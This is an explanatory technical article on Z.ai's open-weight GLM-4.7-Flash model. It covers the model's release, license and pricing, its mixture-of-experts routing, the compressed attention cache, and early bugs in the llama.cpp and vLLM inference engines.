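# GLM-4.7-Flash, Z.ai's 30-billion-parameter model for local coding and agent use

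## What Z.ai released in January 2026

GLM-4.7-Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on January 19, 2026. It takes in and produces text, and is mainly used for programming. It has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is small by 2026 standards, and a well-equipped personal computer can run it. Anyone may download and run it without paying Z.ai.

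Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. Outside China, the company was called Zhipu AI until 2025, and some news outlets still used that name afterward. It calls its whole line of models GLM, short for General Language Model. The company went public on January 8, eleven days before the release. According to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), its shares rose about 8% that morning, valuing the company at about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion).

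Z.ai was releasing new models every few months. Its release notes, *New Released*, list GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September, GLM-4.7 on December 22 and GLM-5 on February 12, 2026. They date GLM-4.7-Flash, the small companion to GLM-4.7, to January 19, less than four weeks before GLM-5 replaced GLM-4.7 as the flagship. Some accounts give January 20 instead, including a Chinese news item, GMT8 Press' *The Zhipu GLM-4.7-Flash is officially launched and open-sourced* (2026). The difference may be due to time zones.

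### The files and the license

Z.ai released the model as downloadable files and as an online service. The files are on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models, in a repository called *GLM-4.7-Flash*. The repository holds dozens of files of about 1.27 gigabytes each, which contain only the parameters, and a few tiny settings files. Z.ai published the parameters in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits (two bytes) per number, so all 30 billion take up roughly 60 gigabytes.

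Parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights if anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Outsiders can run GLM-4.7-Flash, inspect it and train it further, but they can't rebuild it from scratch because the released files don't include the text Z.ai trained it on. Z.ai and others often call such models "open source", which overstates what has been released.

Z.ai released GLM-4.7-Flash under the MIT license, a short and very permissive license that programmers have used for free software for decades. Anyone may use, change and sell the material, including in a commercial product, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The license appears in the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the weights. Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a re-upload by a company that makes compressed copies of models, reproduces that card in full.

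### A small version of a very large model

GLM-4.7, the December flagship, has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time, according to a copy of Z.ai's download table at OproAI. It has about twelve times as many parameters as GLM-4.7-Flash and uses about ten times as many at a time. At two bytes each, GLM-4.7's parameters take up around 710 gigabytes. Its weights are also open, but few people own a machine that could hold them.

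A smaller version also reduces the load on Z.ai's own servers. The computation needed for each piece of output grows with the number of parameters in use, so the small model needs very roughly a tenth as much as GLM-4.7, which makes it faster and affordable to give away. In the release notes, Z.ai describes GLM-4.7-Flash as the "free-tier version of GLM-4.7" and recommends it for "high-frequency and real-time use cases". The name "Flash" refers to this role and not to a fixed size, since GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, has 320 billion parameters.

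Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-4.7*, describes the large model, GLM-4.7-Flash and its paid variant, GLM-4.7-FlashX, as one series with one list of features, but nearly all the praise and scores on the page are for the large model. GLM-4.7-Flash gets one short paragraph. In it, Z.ai reports that the model did well on front-end and back-end programming in internal tests, without giving numbers, and also recommends it for Chinese writing, translation, long texts and role-play.

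### Tokens, prices and the free tier

The online service is an API, which lets other people's programs send text to Z.ai's servers and get text back. Z.ai bills for it by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of one. *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a page by the chat program company TypingMind, equates a token with about three quarters of an English word; "chatbot" is two tokens.

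The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, is also measured in tokens. Z.ai lists a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 English words, for the GLM-4.7 series. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and the model's own output, which Z.ai caps at 128,000 tokens. TypingMind gives the model's training cutoff as April 2025, so the model has no information about a programming library released after that unless someone puts the manual into the window.

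In the spring of 2026 Z.ai's price list, *Pricing*, had these rates for the three models of the series, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Repeated (cached) input | Output |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | free | free | free |

ToolNavs' *Z.ai Released GLM-4.7-Flash Weights and API* reports that the free tier accepts only one request at a time. FlashX is the high-speed edition for people who need more than that.

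### Coding agents

A language model on its own can only produce text, so a coding agent also needs a program that can open files and run tests, called an agent harness. Suppose a user complains that a web page shows the wrong date. The harness sends the model this complaint and a list of tools for reading files, searching the project and running commands. The model then outputs a request in a fixed format, for example to open a particular file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may next request an edit, and then a run of the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text too. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

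Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and the open-source program Cline are harnesses of this kind. Z.ai advertises its service as compatible with both.

This loop is why people who run agents care so much about long context windows and cheap tokens. If a job has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the text ends up 100,000 tokens long, half of the window. But every step sends the whole text again, 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second and so on, so the job uses 2.55 million input tokens in total. At the full rate, that costs $1.53 with GLM-4.7 and 18 cents with FlashX. Z.ai charges less for text that its servers have kept from an earlier request, and if all the repeated text qualifies, the input costs drop to about 33 cents and 3 cents. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the input is free. The limit of one request at a time hardly affects a single agent, whose steps run one after another,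 but it rules out running several agents side by side or serving a whole office from one free account.

### Why anyone would run it at home

In its announcement on X, quoted by ToolNavs, Z.ai described the model as a "local coding and agentic assistant". Local means that it runs on the user's own hardware, without sending requests to Z.ai's servers. This requires both the model's weights, which are available from Hugging Face, and an inference engine, which loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns input text into output text. Hobbyists favor llama.cpp because it works on ordinary computers, while vLLM and SGLang are engines for servers. New models often come out before the engines are ready for them. According to the model card, vLLM and SGLang at first supported GLM-4.7-Flash only in their development versions.

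The hardware used to run GLM-4.7-Flash locally varies widely. The sample commands in the model card split the model across four graphics processors, which means a workstation or a small server. The *GLM-4.7* download page for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, lists 16 gigabytes of memory as the minimum for the smallest compressed copy.

Privacy is probably the best reason to run the model locally. When an agent works through the API, the harness sends every file it opens to Z.ai's servers. A company may not want its source code there, and a hospital or bank may not be allowed to send its records there. A local model keeps these files on the machine. It also works without an internet connection, such as on a train or inside a closed network.

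Downloading a model also gives users more control over it. The provider of an online model can change it, limit it or withdraw it. For example, GMT8 Press reported that GLM-4.7-Flash replaced the earlier free model, GLM-4.5-Flash, on Z.ai's Chinese platform, BigModel.cn, from the day it launched. Both models were still on the international price list months later. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it, and the owner can even train it further on their own examples.

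Running the model locally saves less money than it seems to. There is no charge per token, but the hardware costs money, and Z.ai's service is already free or close to it. If the 50-step job above costs a few cents on FlashX, a $1,000 graphics card pays for itself only after tens of thousands of such jobs, before counting electricity. Running the model locally does save money for someone who already owns the hardware, or who would otherwise pay for an expensive large model and can do the same work with the small one.

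### The claim and the competition

Z.ai wrote in the model card that GLM-4.7-Flash was "the strongest model in the 30B class" and compared it with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. As its name indicates, the Alibaba model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, meaning that the model uses them to process a given token. This version dates from July 2025 and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

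Z.ai's comparison leaves out a third obvious competitor, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which is nearly the same size and had been released only the month before.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Active parameters |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai | January 2026 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion |
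| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | July 2025 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion |

The "30B class" has no agreed definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stores about 30% fewer parameters than Z.ai's model, so it needs less memory, and a narrow win for Z.ai's model would mean less to someone whose computer has little memory. Yet gpt-oss-20b uses slightly more parameters per token, so it does more calculation for each one. Other models of around 30 billion parameters use all of them for every token, so they fit into the same memory as Z.ai's model but run much more slowly. Z.ai did not compare its model with any of these slower models. Whether they belong in the class depends on whether a user is limited by memory or speed.

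The model card's word "strongest" is vague, since a model can lead at repairing software and trail at mathematics. Z.ai made a more careful claim in its documentation, which could hold up even if the model card's does not. It said that GLM-4.7-Flash had the best scores among open models of comparable size on benchmarks including two tests of agent work: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software issues, and τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations with simulated customers.

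## How the model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters

GLM-4.7-Flash is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. About nine tenths of its parameters are in nearly 3,000 small networks called experts, and the model runs only a few of these for each token.

The model first looks the token up in a table with one row for each of the 154,880 tokens in its vocabulary. The row is a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the token. The vector then passes through 47 layers, each of which adjusts it. After the last layer, the model uses a second table of the same size to turn the vector into a score for every possible next token.

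Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately and contains the experts. *GLM-4.7-Flash-APEX-GGUF*, Myric's page for a compressed copy of the model, gives the layout. The first layer is dense, meaning that every token goes through all of one ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 46 layers has 64 routed experts, of which a token uses four, and one shared expert, which every token uses. A settings file for another model of the same type, in Hugging Face's *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, has the same numbers.

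An expert consists of three matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Two of them, "gate" and "up", each turn the vector's 2,048 numbers into 1,536. The expert applies a smooth function to the gate's results that pushes strongly negative values toward zero, then multiplies each result by the matching one from "up". The third matrix, "down", turns the 1,536 products back into 2,048 numbers. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or Python, and any division of labor among them develops during training.

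### Choosing four experts out of 64

A small component called the router decides which experts a token goes to. It has a vector *r*ᵢ of 2,048 numbers for each expert *i*, and a single extra number *b*ᵢ, the bias. For a token with the vector *x*, the layer does the following:

1. Raw score: *z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x* (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products)
2. Sigmoid score: *s*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ᵢ))
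3. Choice: take the four experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ
4. Weight of each chosen expert: *g*ᵢ = *c* × *s*ᵢ / (sum of the four chosen *s*)
5. Output: the shared expert's result, plus each chosen expert's result times its *g*ᵢ

The sigmoid function in step 2 converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Each expert's score depends only on its own raw score, so several experts can score close to 1 for the same token.

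The layer uses the bias only in step 3. If the four chosen experts have sigmoid scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 3.0, their weights are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, whatever their biases are. The layer then multiplies all four weights by a constant, *c*. According to t6page, a set of personal notes on Z.ai's later model GLM-5.2, that model sets *c* to 2.5 because dividing by the sum leaves each weight small and the routed experts would otherwise contribute too little.

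Modular's *single group router kernel*, which documents a routine for this kind of routing, lists the same steps in the same order. NVIDIA's *GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash* confirms that the Flash model has "expert-bias routing". The final step appears in *deepseek2.cpp*, part of the source code of the inference engine llama.cpp. The engine adds the shared expert's result to that of the routed experts, then adds the sum to the vector that came out of attention, so a layer adjusts the vector rather than replacing it.

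The token then moves to the next layer, which has its own router and 64 experts. Over the 46 layers, one token uses 184 of the 2,944 routed experts. The next token may use a largely different set.

### Keeping all the experts busy

The bias keeps the router from sending most tokens to a handful of experts. Early in training, a few experts happen to be slightly better than the rest. The router sends them more tokens, so they get more training and improve further, and the router then sends them even more. If nothing stops this, the other experts end up taking up memory and contributing almost nothing.

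The older remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. The penalty grows as the load on the experts becomes more uneven. This works, but it may also push the router to spread tokens evenly where that makes the model's predictions worse.

Myric lists GLM-4.7-Flash's method as "noaux_tc", in which "noaux" stands for "no auxiliary loss". With this method, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received in a batch and adjusts the biases directly. The rule in the code of MaxText, a training library from Google, comes down to this:

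new *b*ᵢ = old *b*ᵢ + *u* × sign(average load − load of expert *i*)

Here *u* is a small fixed step, and the sign is +1 for an expert with less than the average load and −1 for one with more. Suppose a batch has 16,000 tokens. The router picks four experts for each token, which makes 64,000 picks, or 1,000 per expert on average. The update lowers the bias of an expert that received 3,000 tokens by *u* and raises the bias of one that received 200 by the same amount. If *u* is 0.001, a few hundred batches can move a bias by 0.2 or 0.3. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a change that large leads the router to start picking the underused expert for some tokens.

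The bias still sometimes makes the router choose a lower-scoring expert over a higher-scoring one. The harm is limited because the output weights don't include the bias, so an expert chosen despite a low score also gets a low weight. As t6page points out, keeping the bias out of the weights also keeps it out of the calculation that training uses to adjust the router, so the router can learn from prediction errors alone.

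There is some indirect evidence that GLM-4.7-Flash uses nearly all its experts. Myric ran a mixture of about 70% program code and 30% prose through the model to see which parameters mattered most. In only nine groups of matrices, probably belonging to three layers, one expert out of 64 was never used. This rules out large numbers of unused experts, but some may still be used more often than others.

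The biases stay fixed after training and are part of the published weights. An inference engine has to use them with the same kind of score they were adjusted for.

### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 1,536 entries, or about 9.4 million parameters. The 64 routed experts in each of 46 layers have 27.8 billion parameters in total. Each token uses four of these experts per layer, which have 1.74 billion parameters across all 46 layers.

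Myric puts the whole model at 31.2 billion parameters, which break down roughly as follows:

| Part | Stored (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Routed experts | 27.8 | 1.74 |
| Shared experts | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Attention, the dense layer and the routers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Output table | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Input table | 0.32 | one row |
| Draft layer | 1.28 | not counted |
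| Total | 31.2 | about 3.6 |

The figure for attention, the dense layer and the routers is Myric's total minus the other parts. The optional draft layer predicts upcoming tokens to speed up output. Without it, the model has 29.9 billion parameters, which is presumably where the "30B" comes from. llama.cpp's code allows for either 47 or 48 layers in this model because a file may or may not count the draft layer.

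Sources disagree about the number of active parameters. Unsloth's copy of the model card ("30B-A3B") and NVIDIA give 3 billion, while Myric and Unsloth's own guide give about 3.6 billion. None of them shows the calculation, but the two vocabulary tables can explain the difference. The model reads only one row of the input table for each token, so it makes sense to leave that table out. But it multiplies a vector by the whole output table, and counting that table gives about 3.6 billion. Leaving out both tables gives about 3.3 billion, which rounds to 3.

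The 3.6 billion figure is the better guide to speed, because the model has to compute with the output table for every token it produces. gpt-oss-20b also has 3.6 billion active parameters, so the two models may do about the same amount of computation with their weights, even though Z.ai gives its model's figure as 3 billion.

### Less work per token, but not less memory

Using only some of the parameters for each token reduces computation. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so GLM-4.7-Flash needs about 7 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 60 billion. Attention adds more operations for both as the text gets longer.

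For someone running the model at home, reading fewer parameters from memory probably matters more than doing less arithmetic. The processor has to read every active parameter to produce a token, and on most machines this takes longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-4.7-Flash reads about 7 gigabytes per token, while a dense 30-billion-parameter model reads 60. A graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second could produce at most about 140 tokens per second with GLM-4.7-Flash and 17 with the dense model, if either fitted into its memory.

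This second saving, unlike the saving in calculation, shrinks when the engine processes many tokens at once, such as when it reads a long prompt or serves many users. Different tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random with equal probability, a batch of 16 tokens would use about 64% of the experts in each layer, and a batch of 100 would use practically all of them. The engine would then read nearly the whole model from memory, although one read would serve the whole batch.

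Using only 3 billion parameters per token doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model. The router chooses four of 64 experts in every layer for each token, and nobody can tell in advance which ones the next token will need. All 30 billion parameters therefore have to be somewhere the processor can reach quickly. An engine can leave some of them on disk, but this is slow. The 184 routed experts for a single token take up about 3.5 gigabytes in the original format. A fast drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would need 0.7 seconds to fetch them, so if none were already in memory, the model would produce fewer than two tokens per second.

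Deleting experts reduces the memory the model needs without changing the computation per token. *GLM-4.7-Flash-REAP-Code-48E*, published by buugiiiiii, keeps 48 routed experts per layer, chosen with programming in mind. It still uses four of them for each token, so the number of active parameters stays the same. By the count above, this removes 6.9 billion stored parameters. The smaller model may do worse on text that relied on the deleted experts.

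### The wrong scoring function in llama.cpp

For about two days after GLM-4.7-Flash was released, llama.cpp used the wrong scoring function to choose the model's experts. The model still ran, but its output was often bad.

The engine, llama.cpp, uses its own file format, so somebody has to convert each new model, and programmers have to add support for its design. The volunteer ddh0 (2026) added support for GLM-4.7-Flash in *support Glm4MoeLite*, which reviewers approved on January 19. The model's design closely resembles that of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, so llama.cpp runs it with its existing DeepSeek-V2 code. DeepSeek-V2 files don't specify a scoring function, and llama.cpp uses one called softmax when none is specified. The settings file for GLM-4.7-Flash didn't specify one either, so the converted files didn't, and llama.cpp used softmax instead of the sigmoid.

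Other engines could avoid the problem. vLLM runs GLM-4.7-Flash with *glm4 moe*, its code for Z.ai's larger models, unchanged. That code hard-codes the sigmoid, so it doesn't need the missing entry.

Softmax turns the raw scores into shares of a total:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all experts)

Softmax shares add up to 1, so with 64 experts the average share is only 0.016. Without a bias, the router would choose the same experts with softmax as with sigmoid, because both functions rise with the raw score and so rank the experts in the same order. But the training program had adjusted the biases to sigmoid scores, which are much larger, so the same biases can outweigh the softmax shares.

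A hypothetical layer that has six experts and uses two per token illustrates the effect. Experts A and B were chosen often in training and have negative biases, while E and F were chosen rarely and have positive ones.

| Expert | Raw score | Bias | Sigmoid | Sigmoid + bias | Softmax | Softmax + bias |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.73 | **0.63** | 0.32 | 0.22 |
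| B | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.69 | **0.59** | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| E | −0.6 | +0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.07 | **0.27** |
| F | −0.8 | +0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.05 | **0.25** |

With the sigmoid, the router chooses A and B, the two experts that suit the token best, but with softmax it chooses E and F, the two that suit it worst. Step 4 compounds the error by dividing the chosen experts' scores by their sum, so E and F get weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and contribute at full strength despite their tiny original scores. Even when the router chooses the right experts, softmax gives them different weights from the ones the model was trained with.

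None of this causes an error message, because every number has a permitted value. The shared expert and the attention parts still work correctly, which is probably why the output was degraded rather than nonsense. AI-Radar's *Issues in the GLM-4.7-Flash implementation in llama.cpp* reported that llama.cpp's token probabilities differed notably from vLLM's, and that users complained of infinite loops and overlong reasoning. Comparing probabilities between two engines is a good way to find this kind of fault, because a strange answer on its own could just mean the model is weak.

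Users first worked around the fault manually. AI-Radar's *GLM 4.7 and llama.cpp* relayed one user's instructions, which included a command-line option that overrode the scoring function. The same user warned that existing compressed files might need to be remade, probably because people who compress a model often run it on sample text first, as Myric did, to find which parameters need the most precision. With the wrong experts running, they would have measured the wrong parameters.

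On January 21, Unsloth announced that llama.cpp had fixed the fault and asked users to download its corrected files. Unsloth also added the missing sigmoid entry to the settings file in its copy of the model. The current llama.cpp code also treats a file as GLM-4.7-Flash and uses the sigmoid if the file doesn't specify a scoring function, has 47 or 48 layers, and has a vocabulary of exactly 154,880 tokens. This check is crude but practical, since it also covers old files that nobody has replaced.

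Anyone who tested GLM-4.7-Flash in llama.cpp before the fix was using a damaged version, unless they had overridden the setting. The fault doesn't explain every complaint, though. danielhanchen wrote in *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0* that many people were still having trouble with the model, and that the trouble went away when they turned off the repeat penalty, a sampling setting unrelated to the router.

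## How the model remembers a long context

Attention brings in information from earlier in a text by using data about every earlier token. The engine keeps this data in a part of memory called the KV cache, which grows with the text. For a full context window, an ordinary design with the same dimensions as GLM-4.7-Flash would need a cache of 195 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the weights. GLM-4.7-Flash needs 11 gigabytes because it stores the data in compressed form.

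### Queries, keys and values

Each of the model's 47 layers has 20 attention heads. A head is a set of matrices that turns each token's vector into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process a token with the query *q*, the head compares *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token *j* so far, including the current one:

1. Score: *s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / 16
2. Share: *a*ⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of e^(*s*) over all tokens so far)
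3. Output: the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share *a*ⱼ

The 16 is the square root of the key's length, 256, and keeps the scores from getting too large. Step 2 is the softmax function, which is correct here, though it was wrong for the router. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the output is 67% of the first token's value, 24% of the second's and 9% of the third's. In this way, when the model reaches a line of code that uses a variable, a head can bring in information from the line that defined it.

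A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the engine can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the engine would have to run the whole text through all 47 layers again for every new token. Z.ai presumably charges less for repeated input because a server that still has the cache for the start of a text only has to process the rest.

But each token adds a key and a value to the cache for every head in every layer. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, which describes how the company runs much larger models, reports that with long contexts the cache usually fills a graphics processor's memory before the weights do.

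### Multi-head latent attention

The older way to shrink the cache is to have several heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares a key and a value per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses grouped-query attention, with four keys and values for 32 query heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), models with either method perform worse than models whose heads all have their own keys and values.

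DeepSeek introduced another method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), with its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024, and Z.ai adopted it for GLM-4.7-Flash. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the steps, and Myric lists the sizes that GLM-4.7-Flash uses. For a token whose vector *h* has 2,048 numbers, a layer does the following:

1. Multiply *h* by a matrix to get a compressed vector *c* of 512 numbers, the latent.
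2. Multiply *h* by another matrix to get 64 numbers, and adjust them for the token's position in the text. All 20 heads share the result, *p*.
3. Store *c* and *p*, which have 576 numbers together.
4. When a head *i* needs the token's key and value, multiply *c* by that head's matrix *K*ᵢ to get 192 numbers of the key, and by its matrix *V*ᵢ to get a value of 256 numbers.
5. Attach *p* to the 192 numbers to complete the key, which then also has 256 numbers.

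The 20 keys and 20 values contain 10,240 numbers in total, five times as many as the vector *h* they come from. An uncompressed cache is therefore highly redundant, and the engine could save a lot of memory by storing *h* instead. MLA stores only about a quarter as many numbers as *h* has. This can lose information, but the model is trained with this bottleneck throughout, so it learns to fit what later tokens will need into the 512 numbers.

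The DeepSeek-V3 report describes the quality as comparable to ordinary attention's, and the *Review* as better. Both discuss DeepSeek's models, which differ from Z.ai's in size and training.

The 64 position numbers are separate because of a shortcut that makes MLA fast. Rebuilding the keys of 200,000 earlier tokens for every new token would be very slow. But the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result:

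*q* · (*K*ᵢ*c*) = (*K*ᵢᵀ*q*) · *c*

Here *q* is the part of the query that the head compares with the 192 numbers, and *K*ᵢᵀ is the matrix *K*ᵢ with its rows and columns swapped. The engine can multiply *q* by *K*ᵢᵀ once and then compare the result directly with every stored latent. For the values, the engine adds up the latents, each weighted by its share, and then multiplies the sum by *V*ᵢ once.

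Encoding position in the whole key would prevent this. The model marks position with RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in a query or key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Rotating the whole key would put a different rotation between *q* and *K*ᵢ for each earlier token, so the engine could no longer do one multiplication for all of them. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, describes its solution of keeping position in a small separate key and leaving the rest unrotated.

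With the shortcut, the engine does 1,088 multiplications for each head and earlier token (576 for the score and 512 for the sum) instead of 512, roughly twice as many. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile when the model produces one token at a time, because reading from memory then takes longer than calculating.

### 54 kilobytes per token

In bf16, the cache grows with every token by:

- compressed: (512 + 64) × 47 layers × 2 bytes = 54,144 bytes
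- uncompressed: 20 heads × (256 + 256) × 47 layers × 2 bytes = 962,560 bytes

The model accepts up to 202,752 tokens. At that length, the cache would take 11 gigabytes with MLA and 195 without, so MLA makes it about 18 times smaller. In the 50-step agent job that ended with 100,000 tokens, the cache would reach 5.4 gigabytes with MLA and 96 without. Every conversation needs its own cache, so ten such agents running at once would need 54 gigabytes with MLA, nearly as much as the weights.

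In *The KV-Cache of Small MoEs*, Marie (2026) calculated the cache bytes per token for four small mixture-of-experts models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is newer and slightly larger than GLM-4.7-Flash. The table adds the uncompressed figure for GLM-4.7-Flash and the size of each cache at 202,752 tokens.

| Model | How it limits the cache | Bytes per token | Cache at 202,752 tokens |
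| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash without MLA | no limit | 962,560 | 195 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 keys and values for 32 heads | 98,304 | 19.9 GB |
| GLM-4.7-Flash with MLA | one latent per token and layer | 54,144 | 11.0 GB |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | full attention in 10 of 40 layers | 20,480 | 4.2 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | attention in 6 of 52 layers | 6,144 | 1.2 GB |

GLM-4.7-Flash needs a little over half as much cache as Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two models Z.ai compared it with, but almost nine times as much as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which Z.ai left out. Nemotron has few attention layers. Most of its other layers either hold experts or keep a running summary of the text that stays the same size however long the text gets. According to Marie, that summary is usually under 200 megabytes. So MLA is efficient for a model with full attention in every layer, but a model with fewer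 attention layers can have a much smaller cache.

Some published cache sizes for GLM-4.7-Flash are wrong. Myric gives the correct 11 gigabytes with MLA, but its figure of 342 gigabytes without MLA is too high. Myric probably counted keys and values twice and left out the position part, because a calculation that adds 192 key numbers to 256 value numbers and doubles the sum gives exactly that figure. Joshua8 AI's *128k Context on a Single Consumer GPU* (2026) puts the uncompressed cache at about 29 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which is too low, since the model's dimensions give 123 gigabytes.

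Storing the cache with 8 bits per number halves it again, to 5.5 gigabytes at full length. Cloudflare does this with Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and can fit about 1.37 million tokens in the same memory instead of 686,000. It may not work as well with GLM-4.7-Flash, because a vLLM user reported in *Severe Looping/Repetitive Output when using --kv-cache-dtype fp8* that the model repeated itself badly with an 8-bit cache. This is one user's report, and the model has also looped for other reasons, so it is worth comparing the output with that of a 16-bit cache before switching.

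### The missing name in vLLM

In the first days after release, many people who ran the model in vLLM got no benefit from MLA. Benjamin Marie reported in his newsletter The Kaitchup (*This Week*) that only about 20,000 tokens fit on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, roughly a tenth of what he expected from a standard model of this size. Others had the same problem. The third discussion thread on Z.ai's Hugging Face page, titled "Enormous KV-cache size?", drew 23 replies.

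At 962,560 bytes each, 20,000 tokens take up about 19 gigabytes. A 96-gigabyte card could plausibly have that much left after loading 60 gigabytes of weights and setting aside working memory. The same 19 gigabytes would hold about 355,000 tokens in compressed form, far more than the model accepts.

vLLM has two versions of the attention code for GLM-4.7-Flash, one that stores latents and one that stores full keys and values. To choose between them, it checked the model's type against a list of types that use MLA. The list included several DeepSeek and Kimi models, but not "glm4_moe_lite", the type name of GLM-4.7-Flash. The settings file did specify a latent of 512 numbers, but vLLM checked that entry only for models on the list. It therefore rebuilt every key and value and stored them all.

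The model's answers stayed correct because both versions compute the same thing. In this respect the fault was milder than the one in llama.cpp, which made the model use the wrong experts. Someone running short prompts on a GPU with plenty of memory might never have noticed it.

The fix was to add the missing name to the list. vLLM hadn't adopted it when Marie wrote his newsletter that week, and Joshua8 AI found that the January 21 development version still lacked it. Joshua8 AI's page shows how to add the line by hand. With the change and weights compressed to about four bits each, a 32-gigabyte card had 8.7 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for about 160,000 tokens. Another user, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Make GLM-4.7-Flash go BRRRRR*, made the same change and ran the model with its full window of 202,752 tokens on a single small desktop computer, although it was much slower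 with long texts.

vLLM seems to have used MLA for this model by mid-February. On February 17, the programmer haosdent (2026), in *Fix MLA attention crash with AWQ/GPTQ quantized models*, proposed a fix for crashes with 4-bit copies of GLM-4.7-Flash. The MLA code was looking for a matrix under a name that those compressed copies don't use. The crash could only happen if vLLM was already running the model as MLA. The project accepted the fix on March 13.

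Some guides still say that GLM-4.7-Flash needs ten times as much cache as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. For example, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a guide by the graphics processor rental company Vast.ai, lists 20 key-value heads for GLM-4.7-Flash and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and puts both numbers into the formula for ordinary attention. The result is about 962 kilobytes per token for GLM-4.7-Flash and 96 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the guide recommends more than 250 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full context window.

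The figure of 20 heads is correct, and Marie gives the same number. The mistake is to assume that the engine stores a key and a value for each head. The guide has readers install a special version of the SGLang engine because the standard one "lacks MLA support for GLM-4.7-Flash", but then calculates memory use without accounting for MLA. It sets the window to 8,192 tokens, for which a compressed cache takes less than half a gigabyte. The tenfold figure is accurate for an engine without MLA support, and it may have persisted because many early users had such an engine.

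### How well the model uses a long text

The model accepts up to 202,752 tokens, but its answers may get worse long before the text reaches that length. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, warns of two problems that a single score can hide. Performance can collapse as the text gets longer, and a model that is good at finding facts in a long text may still do poorly at real tasks that involve one.

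GLM-4.7-Flash is very good at finding facts. *AsyncTLS* (2026), a paper on faster attention, tested it on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that mostly involve finding or tracking items in a long text. Wizwand's *In-Context Retrieval on RULER* lists these scores for the unmodified model:

| Task | Score |
| :--- | :--- |
| Finding several facts at once | 99.55 |
| Finding all the values for one item | 99.75 |
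| Following chains of variable assignments | 100 |
| Picking out the most frequent words | 95.2 |
| Answering questions, first set | 53.6 |
| Answering questions, second set | 66.25 |
| Average | 85.73 |

The low question-answering scores may not be due to length, since the model might miss many of the same questions with a short text. Wizwand also doesn't list the lengths of the texts, so the scores aren't enough to judge how well the model performs near its context limit.

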